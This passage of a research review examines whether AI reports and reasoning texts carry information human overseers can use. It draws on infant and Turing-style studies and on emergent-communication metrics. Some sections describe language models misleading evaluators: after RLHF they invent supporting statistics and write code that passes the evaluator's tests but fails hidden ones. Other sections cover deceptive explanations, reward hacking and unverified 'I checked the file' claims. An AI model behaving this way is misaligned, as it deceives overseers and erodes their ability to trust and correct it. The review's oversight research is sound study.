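Variation matters because a pure echo gives the listener no new information. In information theory, a reply with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. If four replies are equally likely, each carries 2 bits. If the reply is always an exact copy, anyone who heard the original can predict it, so *p* is 1 and the reply carries 0 bits. An echo can still confirm that a message arrived, which is why pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers, but it adds no other information.

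Random replies are hard to predict but unrelated to what came before. Tauzin and Gergely (2021), in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, therefore compared identical and partly varied replies with random ones. Judging by the reported statistics, they tested 144 infants, 48 in each condition. Only the partly varied replies led infants to look more at the object the shape had turned towards. The effect was moderate, and looking times don't directly measure what an infant thinks is happening.

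Slightly older infants also seem to expect varied exchanges to pass on information. According to *Meaning as mentalization*, 13-month-olds expected a cartoon creature to correct its false belief about where an object was only after it exchanged suitably varied signals with another creature. Both creatures were animations and had no beliefs. ELIZA produced a similar pattern in words by repeating part of a user's sentence and adding a stock phrase.

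### Telling a live partner from a recording

Very young infants can notice that something is wrong when a partner stops responding to them. In a 1985 experiment, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen let two- and three-month-olds see their mothers live over a video link and then played them a recording of the same behaviour. The recording left the infants puzzled and upset, and they looked at their mothers less.

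Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, gave adults a comparable task. People could only slide a cursor along a line and hear a sound when they crossed another cursor, whereas Turing tests usually involve a conversation. In the middle block of rounds, they could also see both cursors. The researchers changed partners at random from round to round so that pairs couldn't develop private strategies.

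In the first study, 70 people met a live partner, a program that moved steadily back and forth, or a recording of a person. The recordings came from earlier sessions in which two people had correctly recognised each other as human. After each 30-second round, participants chose "person" or "machine" and learned which answer counted as correct.

| What participants met | Called a person: sound only, first block | Called a person: sound and sight | Called a person: sound only, last block |
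|---|---|---|---|
| Live partner | 59% | 70% | 56% |
| Recording of a person | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Oscillating program | 34% | 5% | 30% |

People called the recording a person at least as often as they called the live partner one. Most said they had relied on cues such as speed or the pattern of sounds, and only 11% of their explanations were clearly about whether the other cursor was responding to them. Barone and colleagues think participants called regular movement a machine and irregular movement a person. In a sense, participants were right about the recording, since a person had made those movements.

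The second study used only live partners and recordings, and asked 48 people directly which of the two they had met. This time 65% of the explanations were clearly about mutual responsiveness, but this cue helped only a little. When people could see the cursors, they recognised a live partner 73% of the time, but they identified recordings only 53% of the time, which was no better than chance. With sound alone, they did no better than chance with either.

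The researchers suggest that a recording can seem interactive because the participant responds to it. If I adjust my movements to yours, our movements will fit together even if you aren't adjusting to mine. To find out whether you are, I have to do something unexpected and see if you react.

Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection*, put 200 people into 100 pairs and kept the pairs the same for all 48 trials. In each 20-second trial, a player moved a square around a two-dimensional space that also contained a circle. The partner controlled the circle in half the trials, and a bot controlled it in the other half. After each trial, the player judged whether the circle was the partner or the bot, and then learned the answer.

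All the bots replayed human movements and none could react. For some pairs, the bot replayed someone from a different pair, and players gave the right answer 87.4% of the time. For the others, it replayed the player's own partner, usually from one of their last few trials together, and players were right only 60.0% of the time. Forty-eight pairs did better than chance when the bot replayed a stranger, compared with 22 when it replayed the partner. So bots that used the pair's own history often fooled players, though players as a whole still did somewhat better than guessing.

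The difference came largely from shared conventions. Many players developed a pattern to show that they were human, such as visiting the corners or moving in a circle. A pair could keep using a pattern that had worked if the bot was copying a stranger, but a bot copying the partner might reproduce it a few trials later, so players could no longer rely on it to identify a human. Players who repeated themselves more were better at spotting a stranger's recording. When the bot copied their partner, returning to the same positions made them less accurate, although repeating the same sequence of moves did not. Copying the partner therefore interfered with the kind of stable signal that had helped pairs succeed in the Embodied Communication Game.

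Some pairs got around this by reacting to each other. The researchers measured responsiveness by how well a player's moves predicted the partner's moves about 400 milliseconds later. Contrary to their prediction, greater responsiveness did not improve accuracy in general. In an unplanned analysis, it helped when players were with their human partner, but only in the condition where the bot copied that partner. As the researchers had predicted, pairs that did better than chance in that condition were more responsive than successful pairs facing a stranger's recording. This makes sense, because those facing the recording could still recognise their partner by a familiar pattern and had little need to test for a live response.

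### Which cues can imitation supply?

A recording can supply some of the cues people relied on in these experiments, and a program that reacts can supply more.

| Cue | Where people relied on it | Can a recording supply it? | Can a reactive program supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement with no practical purpose | Scott-Phillips and colleagues; Royka and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Responsiveness to the observer | Johnson, Slaughter and Carey; Csibra and colleagues | No, unless the observer does all the adapting | Yes |
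| Replies that partly vary | Tauzin and Gergely | Yes, for someone watching the exchange | Yes |
| A pattern private to the pair | Müller and colleagues | Only with access to the pair's history | Only with access to the pair's history |
| Mutual adjustment | Barone and colleagues; Müller and colleagues | No, though people may think they see it | Probably |

The last entry is a prediction. Müller and colleagues deliberately gave their bots no ability to react, but they think someone could build one that reacts, and that people probably couldn't tell it from a human in this task.

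A chatbot already has most of these advantages. It learned from human writing, it responds to what the user has just written, and its replies are neither exact echoes nor random. It also has the conversation so far, so it can pick up a private joke or an agreed abbreviation and use it correctly. An overseer who feels that a system is really talking to her may therefore be reacting to cues that the system would supply whether or not it had checked the file. (Why a cue loses its value once imitators can produce it cheaply is a question for signalling theory.)

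In both games where pairs developed signals, the players also found out the truth after every round. The Embodied Communication Game revealed all the colours, so if a player circled the box whether or not he had a red square, his partner would soon have learned to ignore the circling. Müller's players learned whether they had just met a person or a bot, and could drop a pattern that had stopped working. An overseer who reads "no errors" in report after report but never opens the files doesn't get that correction.

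## How is it measured whether a message carries information and is used?

Researchers who build artificial agents have much more control than the players in those games. They decide what the sender sees, record every message, and can change a message before it reaches the receiver, so they can measure communication without relying on anyone's impression of it.

The agents are usually small neural networks that start without a shared language. In one well-known game, the first network sees two photographs, one of them marked as the target, and sends a single symbol to a second network. The second network sees the same photographs in random order and has to pick the target. Both get a reward if it picks correctly, and training makes the behaviour that earned rewards more likely. The symbols have no preset meanings. Researchers call the study of such systems emergent communication, and *Emergent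 Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys the field.

The networks in this game can succeed reliably only by communicating. In many other games, the agents also move around or choose actions for themselves and may do well without telling each other anything, so researchers need to look at the messages as well as the rewards.

### Signalling and listening

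*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides communication into two links, positive signalling and positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages statistically depend on its observations or actions. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiver's beliefs or behaviour. Formally, an agent listens if at least one message would lead it to act differently than a blank message would. Almost any agent meets these definitions to some degree, so the useful question is how strong each link is.

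A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, which Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced. It is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is how often the action and the message occur together, and p(a) p(m) is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. When they are unrelated, these two values are equal, so the logarithm and the score are both 0. The same formula works if we replace the action with something the sender observed.

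Lowe and colleagues propose measuring listening by the causal influence of communication. They stop a game just before the receiver acts, substitute each message the sender could have sent, and record how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. They then calculate the mutual information between message and action within that game and average the result over many games.

Doing this within each game matters. Suppose a sender always truthfully announces what it will do, and the receiver always makes the best response. If the payoffs change at random from game to game, the best response to "I'll do 1" will be one action in half the games and the other action in the rest. An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, pools all the games, so it would show no relation between the message and the receiver's action, even though the receiver uses every message.

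### A worked example

Suppose half the files in a folder are clean and half are faulty. A system reports on each file and names the right state 90% of the time. Before reading a report, the overseer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the file. Afterwards there is still a 10% chance that the report is wrong, so the uncertainty that remains is:

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

The report therefore carries 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. The formula for speaker consistency gives the same result. Each of the two correct pairings occurs 45% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 5%, while each would occur 25% of the time by chance:

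0.9 log₂ (0.45 ÷ 0.25) + 0.1 log₂ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

So a system that is right 90% of the time conveys only about half as much information as a perfect one. But if 90% of the files are clean and the system always writes "clean", it is still right 90% of the time, and its reports carry 0 bits.

Now consider the receiver. Suppose the overseer approves every file that the system calls clean and rejects every file that it calls faulty. If we show her each report equally often for the same file, her decision always follows the report, and the causal influence is 1 bit. (The equal weighting matters. If we counted only the reports that the system would actually make about that file, a perfect system would leave us with just one report to try. The influence would then be 0, even if she followed every report blindly.)

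Suppose instead that she approves every file, regardless of the report. The system hasn't changed, so its signalling score is still 0.53 bits. But she makes the same decision after either report, so the influence falls to 0.

### Messages that nobody used

Lowe and colleagues found this pattern in agents they had trained. Two agents each chose an action, and a table of payoffs determined what each received for each combination of actions. Their interests only partly overlapped. Both could see all the payoffs, and they took turns sending one symbol, then acted at the same time. The agents had two, four or eight actions, and slightly more symbols than actions.

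When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for each round, which made it harder for the agents to predict each other and seemed to give them a reason to communicate. Their messages then predicted their next actions. In the smallest games, speaker consistency was about 0.20 nats (0.29 bits), compared with 0.001 nats for random messages. A sender that correctly named one of two equally likely actions 80% of the time would convey about 0.29 bits. A chart of the agents' behaviour also showed one of them clearly signalling what it was about to do. From these results, the agents seemed to be telling each other their plans.

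But when the researchers changed the messages, the other agent hardly ever responded. The influence score was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the smallest games, 97.9% of the medium ones and 99.9% of the largest.

In another experiment, agents were trained while a program replaced each message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it, so they couldn't have earned anything by being informative. Their original messages still predicted their actions about as well as when messages got through. Average rewards in the smallest games were also almost the same, at 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with real ones.

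| How the researchers trained the agents | Speaker consistency, 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| With messages scrambled before arrival | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Without training the part that produces messages | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show where the correlation came from. Each agent normally used one network, which split only at the end into an output for actions and an output for messages. To choose good actions, the shared part of the network had to learn to separate situations that called for different actions. The message output received the same information, already separated this way, so it tended to produce different symbols for different actions even without training. When actions and messages came from separate networks, most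 of the correlation disappeared.

The agents had little reason to use these accidental hints, because the payoffs already contained the same information. When the researchers trained classifiers to predict what an agent would do, the classifiers were about as accurate without the agent's message as with it.

Lowe and colleagues suspect that this can happen whenever messages and actions share part of a network, but they don't claim it is common. A language model uses the same network to choose which tool to run and to write its report, so its text could also contain accidental clues to its behaviour. This is only a possibility, since the experiments used tiny networks trained on simple games.

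### Removing a message and swapping it

A simpler test of listening is to remove the messages and see whether the agents do worse. Lowe and colleagues advise against this, because a network may fail on a blank message only because it wasn't trained on any. Researchers can instead compare agents trained with a channel to agents trained without one. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) measures listening by the gain in reward from adding a channel. But Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a channel also gives a network extra capacity, which may help it learn even if the agents aren't communicating.

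*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by how accurately a classifier can predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. This is weaker evidence than an intervention would give, because if both agents see the same payoffs, one agent's messages may predict the other's actions without affecting them.

Replacing a message with a real message about something else avoids the problem with blanks. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) does this with language-model agents that send each other internal activations instead of text. The receiver gets one of four inputs: no message, the sender's message about the current problem, the sender's message about a different problem, or a message the receiver generated itself with the same amount of computation.

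They tested Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 60 competition mathematics problems. A message about the problem at hand raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points over no message. But a message about a different problem also raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points came from the message's problem-specific content. On 100 simpler arithmetic problems, the overall effect was only −1 point because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Messages about other problems lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and having the right content added 5.17. The receiver did slightly better with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference could have been due to chance.

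Researchers can also change what the sender knows and measure the effect on the receiver. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, when researchers replaced the sender's fact on one task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9%. The second figure is better evidence of communication, since a disturbance alone might make the receiver change its answer.

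Comparing agents' messages with random ones can also be informative. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents exchange lists of ten numbers with no assigned meaning before playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents' actions were related to the numbers they had generated for each other. When a program supplied random numbers instead, the researchers found no relation in single-round games and only a chance-level one in repeated games. So the agents weren't simply reacting to the presence of numbers, but this comparison doesn't establish that a particular list caused a particular action.

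### From artificial agents to an overseer

The same scheme applies when a person reads a language model's report.

| Part of the scheme | In Lowe and colleagues' games | For an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| State | The payoffs and the sender's next action | Whether the file has errors, or whether the system opened it |
| Message | A symbol | The report |
| Listener | The other agent | The overseer |
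| Response | The other agent's action | Her decision to rely on the system, correct it or stop it |
| Test of signalling | Change the state and compare the messages | Swap the file, or prevent the system from opening it |
| Test of listening | Change the message and compare the actions | Give her a report about a different file |

The file swap from the earlier sections tests signalling about errors, and we can measure the result in bits. Suppose a system reviews a clean file 20 times and a faulty copy 20 times. It writes "no errors" 19 times about the clean file and nine times about the faulty one. These reports carry about 0.24 bits of information out of a possible 1, although the system was nearly always right about the clean file. Some of this could be luck, so the overseer should also shuffle the reports among the runs many times to see what scores occur by chance.

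The sentence "I checked the file" needs a different test, because it is about the system's own actions. The overseer could make the file impossible to open and see whether the system still outputs the claim that it checked the file.

Listening is harder to test in people than in networks. A researcher can restart a network and give it another message, but an overseer will remember the first report. The researcher would have to randomly assign real and swapped reports across many overseers or many similar files, in an exercise where nobody acts on the decisions. Overseers' decisions may also depend on who they think wrote a report, as well as on its content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates these two effects in language-model agents by changing only which agent some messages are attributed to. A researcher could do the same with overseers by telling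 some of them that a colleague wrote the report.

Comparing reports with decisions isn't enough to show that an overseer uses the reports. If she reads the files herself, her decisions will agree with accurate reports even if she never looks at the reports. The files then have the same role as the payoffs that both of Lowe's agents could see.

In Lowe's games, the messages were informative, but the receivers ignored them. The opposite case is more dangerous for an overseer. If a system writes "no errors" about every file and she approves every file it calls clean, its reports strongly influence her decisions but carry no information about the files. A company that measured only how often its staff followed the system's reports might count this as a success.

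An overseer might also read a report carefully and then do what she would have done anyway. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) counts this as listening, because it requires only that the receiver actively process the message. Lowe's influence score would be 0, because it measures only effects on actions. A researcher could test whether the report changed her beliefs by asking her, before and after she reads it, how likely the file is to contain an error.

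Lowe and colleagues leave open how to apply their findings to communication with people. Peters and colleagues, who reviewed 181 publications, also call for more testing of the existing measures and more analysis of how people and agents actually interact. (Researchers can intervene on a model's reasoning text in a similar way, by treating the model's final answer as the response.)

### By-products and the choice of state

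A message can have a high signalling score without being produced to inform anyone. The messages in Lowe's scrambled games were informative, but no agent received them, and training never rewarded the senders for informing anybody. In the biologists' terms, they were closer to cues than to signals. An overseer can still learn from a by-product like this, but if nothing in training keeps it accurate, it may disappear when the developer changes the model. Most of the correlation disappeared when Lowe's agents had separate networks. The overseer would therefore need to test the by-product again after each update.

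Signalling scores also depend on choosing the right state to measure. In the photograph game, Bouchacourt and Baroni tested trained agents on pictures of random visual noise, and the agents did nearly as well as with photographs. Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that the symbols probably carried information about superficial features of the images. A researcher who had measured only whether the symbols depended on the type of object might have found that they did, and mistaken them for words for objects such as dogs and cars.

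An overseer could make the same mistake. Suppose long files tend to contain more errors, and a system reports errors in every long file without reading it. Its reports carry some information about errors, but only because they depend on length. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) gives a stricter definition that excludes such reports. A message signals one part of what the sender observed only if it still depends on that part when everything else the sender observed is held fixed. Among files of the same length, this system's reports would not depend on errors, which is why the swap test keeps length the same.

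A low score can also mislead. Zhang and Emu had to decide in advance which fact about the sender to look for, and chose whether its answer was correct. A message might reveal little about that but a lot about something else. The information may also be in something other than the words. Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents that learned to inform each other through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of what they wrote.

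Finally, all these scores are averages. In the folder example, the overseer knows that the reports carry 0.53 bits and that one in ten is wrong, but she can't tell from the score which one. She would have to find some difference between that report and the other nine.

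## Can overseers tell by reading an output?

An overseer who knows that one report in ten is wrong would like to identify the wrong ones by reading. She can judge each report by its wording, the reasons the system gives and perhaps its reasoning text. Several research groups have shown people this kind of material and compared their judgements with the facts.

### Right and wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were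 unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

The researchers used a score called AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well readers told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60 when they saw the models' ordinary explanations.

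The models' own confidence did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". So the models had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

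Readers can also trust a system too much overall, even if they rank its answers well. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted judgements into groups by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct, and averaged the gaps:

ECE = Σ (judgements in group ÷ all judgements) × |average confidence − share correct|

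Suppose an overseer is 90% sure of 30 reports, of which 18 are correct, and 50% sure of another 10, of which five are correct. Her confidence differs from the share correct by 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second. The first group makes up 0.75 of the reports, so her error is 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.23. Readers had much larger errors than the models did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers trusted the answers too much.

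Most participants couldn't check the answers against their own knowledge. When the researchers asked them to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Experts would presumably do better, but overseers often use these systems for work they don't have the time or knowledge to check.

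### Length and stated confidence

In a second set of experiments, the models wrote nine versions of each explanation. The researchers told them to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to write a long explanation, a short one, or only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the single-sentence versions had about nine.

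People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. If a system adds three sentences to "I checked the file and found no errors", an overseer will probably trust the report more but may be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

The stated confidence also strongly affected readers, who trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and both more than "I am not sure". But the researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence, so an output could say "I am sure" about an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Readers had no way of knowing that these outputs were performed.

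The researchers then looked only at the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. On these, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. So the same phrases became useful when they reflected the model's internal state. This was a reanalysis of existing judgements, so a system that worded its doubts this way might have a somewhat different effect. An overseer would also need to know that the developer had built the system to do this, since "I am sure" looks the same whether or not it reflects the model's confidence.

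### Reasons for false claims

In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether people spot a false claim more easily when an AI system gives reasons for it. The 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. For 289 people, the feedback was just a label such as "This is FALSE". The other 300 also got an explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive, calling a true headline false or a false one true.

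According to an earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), the researchers made the explanations by having GPT-3 complete sentences beginning "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and keeping the best ones. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour, including a stop in Raleigh.

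A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who did well on a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether someone questions a tempting first answer, were not reliably better protected. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation.

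Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. I put less weight on this because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and because honest explanations have less room to change a rating that is already roughly right.

One property of the explanations did seem to help readers. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if the label had to be correct whenever the explanation was true. For example, one explanation supported a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand by pointing out that Newsmax had been a vocal supporter of Donald Trump. That could be true even if Newsmax had no such plans. When a deceptive explanation was logically invalid, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower. (One sentence in the preprint calls this an increase, but the coefficient is negative and the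 researchers interpret it as a decrease.)

The result for true headlines is less encouraging. If readers had noticed the bad logic in an explanation of why a true headline was false, they should have believed the headline more, but the estimate was −0.31 and could easily have been due to chance. Readers may sometimes reject a bad argument, but this experiment doesn't show that they do so reliably.

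The researchers' labels may also contain mistakes. In an example from its separate trivia experiment, the preprint lists as true the statement that the black box in a plane is black. It labels as "deceptive" the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash, although flight recorders really are orange. This item wasn't among the headlines, but it makes the fact-checking look less dependable.

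Even a reader with perfect logic couldn't always tell from an argument whether its premises were true. If a system writes "The file has no errors, because a senior colleague edited it", an overseer can reject the argument without opening the file. If it writes "I compared every total with the source table, and they all matched", the argument is much better, but she can't tell from the sentence whether the system made the comparison.

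### When training rewards approval

RLHF might teach a model to avoid only the mistakes that raters notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after this training.

In the first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct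 judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on people's ratings of arguments on this same task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

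| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions and problems that both versions of the model got wrong. In all three cases, evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the models were rarely more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

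The evaluators didn't try less hard after training. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after it. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the results didn't depend on a few gullible people.

Evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the passage. Its incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set,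 while the earlier version's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

A probe detected the trained model's errors barely better than chance, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Both models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, were small and are now old, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often current models mislead people. The study also has a more serious problem.

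### A re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. In the question-answering task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. It could reward arguments for sounding right but couldn't check them against the passage.

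The code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, so the model in training saw only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o judged that they didn't in about 86% to 88% of cases. When the team repeated the original training, the model learned to choose "A" almost every time in some runs and "B" almost every time in others.

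They then retrained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the full passages and a few other changes. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no *reward hacking*, by which they meant reward rising while accuracy falls.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support this. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not come back. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but something about the older model or other details of its training must also have contributed to the reward hacking.

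*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, posted on the forum LessWrong, re-ran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and didn't repeat the human study. For programming, it found that the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But it says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the programming result.

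In a reply included in the LessWrong version, the original team points out that cutting off long texts is common, since not every company can afford to train on full ones. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real supervisors don't have time to check every answer against a long document. They have a point, since a manager who approves reports without opening the files is in much the same position as that reward model. But the original paper presented the training as a standard pipeline and didn't mention that the passages were missing, so readers couldn't have known that it was testing such an extreme case.

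I think the human results are still informative, but about a narrower question than the title suggests. For most of its training questions, the model could not have known the answer, so its arguments could not have depended on the relevant part of the story. Training still rewarded it for sounding right. Evaluators who had the passage but not enough time to read it accepted about two thirds of the model's wrong answers. This is good evidence that people in a hurry can mistake merely fluent arguments for informed ones, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments.

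### Which step did the model use?

Evaluators in those studies had to judge whether an answer was correct, but an overseer who reads a model's reasoning text often wants to know how the model reached its answer. If the text mentions a suspicious figure on line 40 and later concludes that the file is fine, she will want to know whether the figure affected that conclusion.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can see such connections. They used reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 school mathematics problems that both models had solved correctly. In each of 50 questions, 80 participants with university degrees saw part of a text, with one sentence marked as the target and four earlier sentences marked as candidates. They had to choose the one candidate whose removal would make the model write a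 different target sentence.

To find the correct choice, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, left the rest alone and had the model write the next sentence again. They always took the model's most probable continuation, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. A score of 2 or lower counted as a real change, and 8 or higher as no change. The researchers left out cases in between and checked 200 ratings by hand.

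In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in total (540 metres). Its reasoning text begins like this:

| Sentence | What the model wrote | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opening remark that James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | B |
| 3 | That it needs the weekly total | |
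| 4 | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | C |
| 5 | That it should first understand the components | D |
| 6 | That James does three sprints per session, three times a week | |
| 7 | "Each sprint is 60 meters." | Target |

B looks like the obvious choice, because it contains the fact that the target repeats. But the correct answer is C. If we write M for the model and *q* for the problem, the test compares

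M(*q*, 1, 2, 3, **4**, 5, 6) with M(*q*, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6)

The first gives "Each sprint is 60 meters." The second, without sentence 4, gives one that starts "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting sentence 2 made no such difference, perhaps because the model could still get the 60 metres from the problem. Each question also gave participants a hint by showing how the changed target sentence would begin.

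On average, participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, a difference of about two correct answers out of 50. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A scientific background, a higher degree or more experience with AI didn't help, and neither did spending longer on a question.

Taking a vote helped a little. The most popular answer was correct on 40% of the 50 questions. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was also correct 40% of the time, so even when people agreed about how the model had reasoned, they were usually wrong. (The abstract gives 42%, but the results section gives 40% for both.)

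Participants also did better on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8% right) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that participants weren't just guessing. They seem to have had an idea of which sentence ought to matter, and for Qwen3 it tended to lead them to the wrong sentence.

In another example, DeepSeek-R1 works out the price of 16 glasses, some of them discounted, and gets $64. It then writes "Wait, is that right?" This sentence depended on the text's opening sentence, "Okay, let's see," and not, as most participants thought, on an earlier calculation of the discount. Without that opening, the model went straight on to state the total. The test doesn't support the natural reading that the model wrote the question because something in the calculation had seemed doubtful.

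### What the test leaves out

The method deletes one sentence at a time, so it can miss information that appears twice. If two sentences both give the price of a glass, deleting either one may have no effect, although deleting both would have one. A participant who picks one of them then counts as wrong under the test, even if the model used the price. The 60 metres in the sprint problem may be an example.

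It also can't test the sentence just before the target, because the model would write that sentence again if the researchers deleted it. The choices therefore never included the sentence most likely to matter.

The definition of a change is also rather broad. In a problem about dance classes, the model first finds 25% of 16 by dividing 16 by 4. After the crucial deletion, it multiplies by 0.25 instead. That counts as a different sentence, although both methods give 4. The test shows what made the model write a particular sentence next, but an overseer usually cares more about what made it reach its conclusion. Always taking the most probable continuation may add to the problem, because when two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial deletion can change which one the model picks and so look like a major influence. Running the model many times with and without each sentence would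 show how large the influence was.

Finally, the problems were easy. If a model can solve a problem with little or no working, more of its reasoning text may be padding. On a harder problem, later steps may have to use earlier results, and people might be better at spotting which results are used. Levy and colleagues expect their main finding to hold in other areas but haven't tested this.

These objections make me doubt that 29% is a good estimate of how well people understand reasoning text in general. But they don't justify assuming that a reader can simply see which steps mattered, because participants had only four choices, a hint and a bonus for doing well, and still barely beat chance. They might have done far better if the researchers had asked whether each calculation was correct, since a reader can check that without knowing what caused the model to write it. Researchers intervene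 on models and use probes to study a further question, whether reasoning text reflects what determined the model's answer.

### Human or AI?

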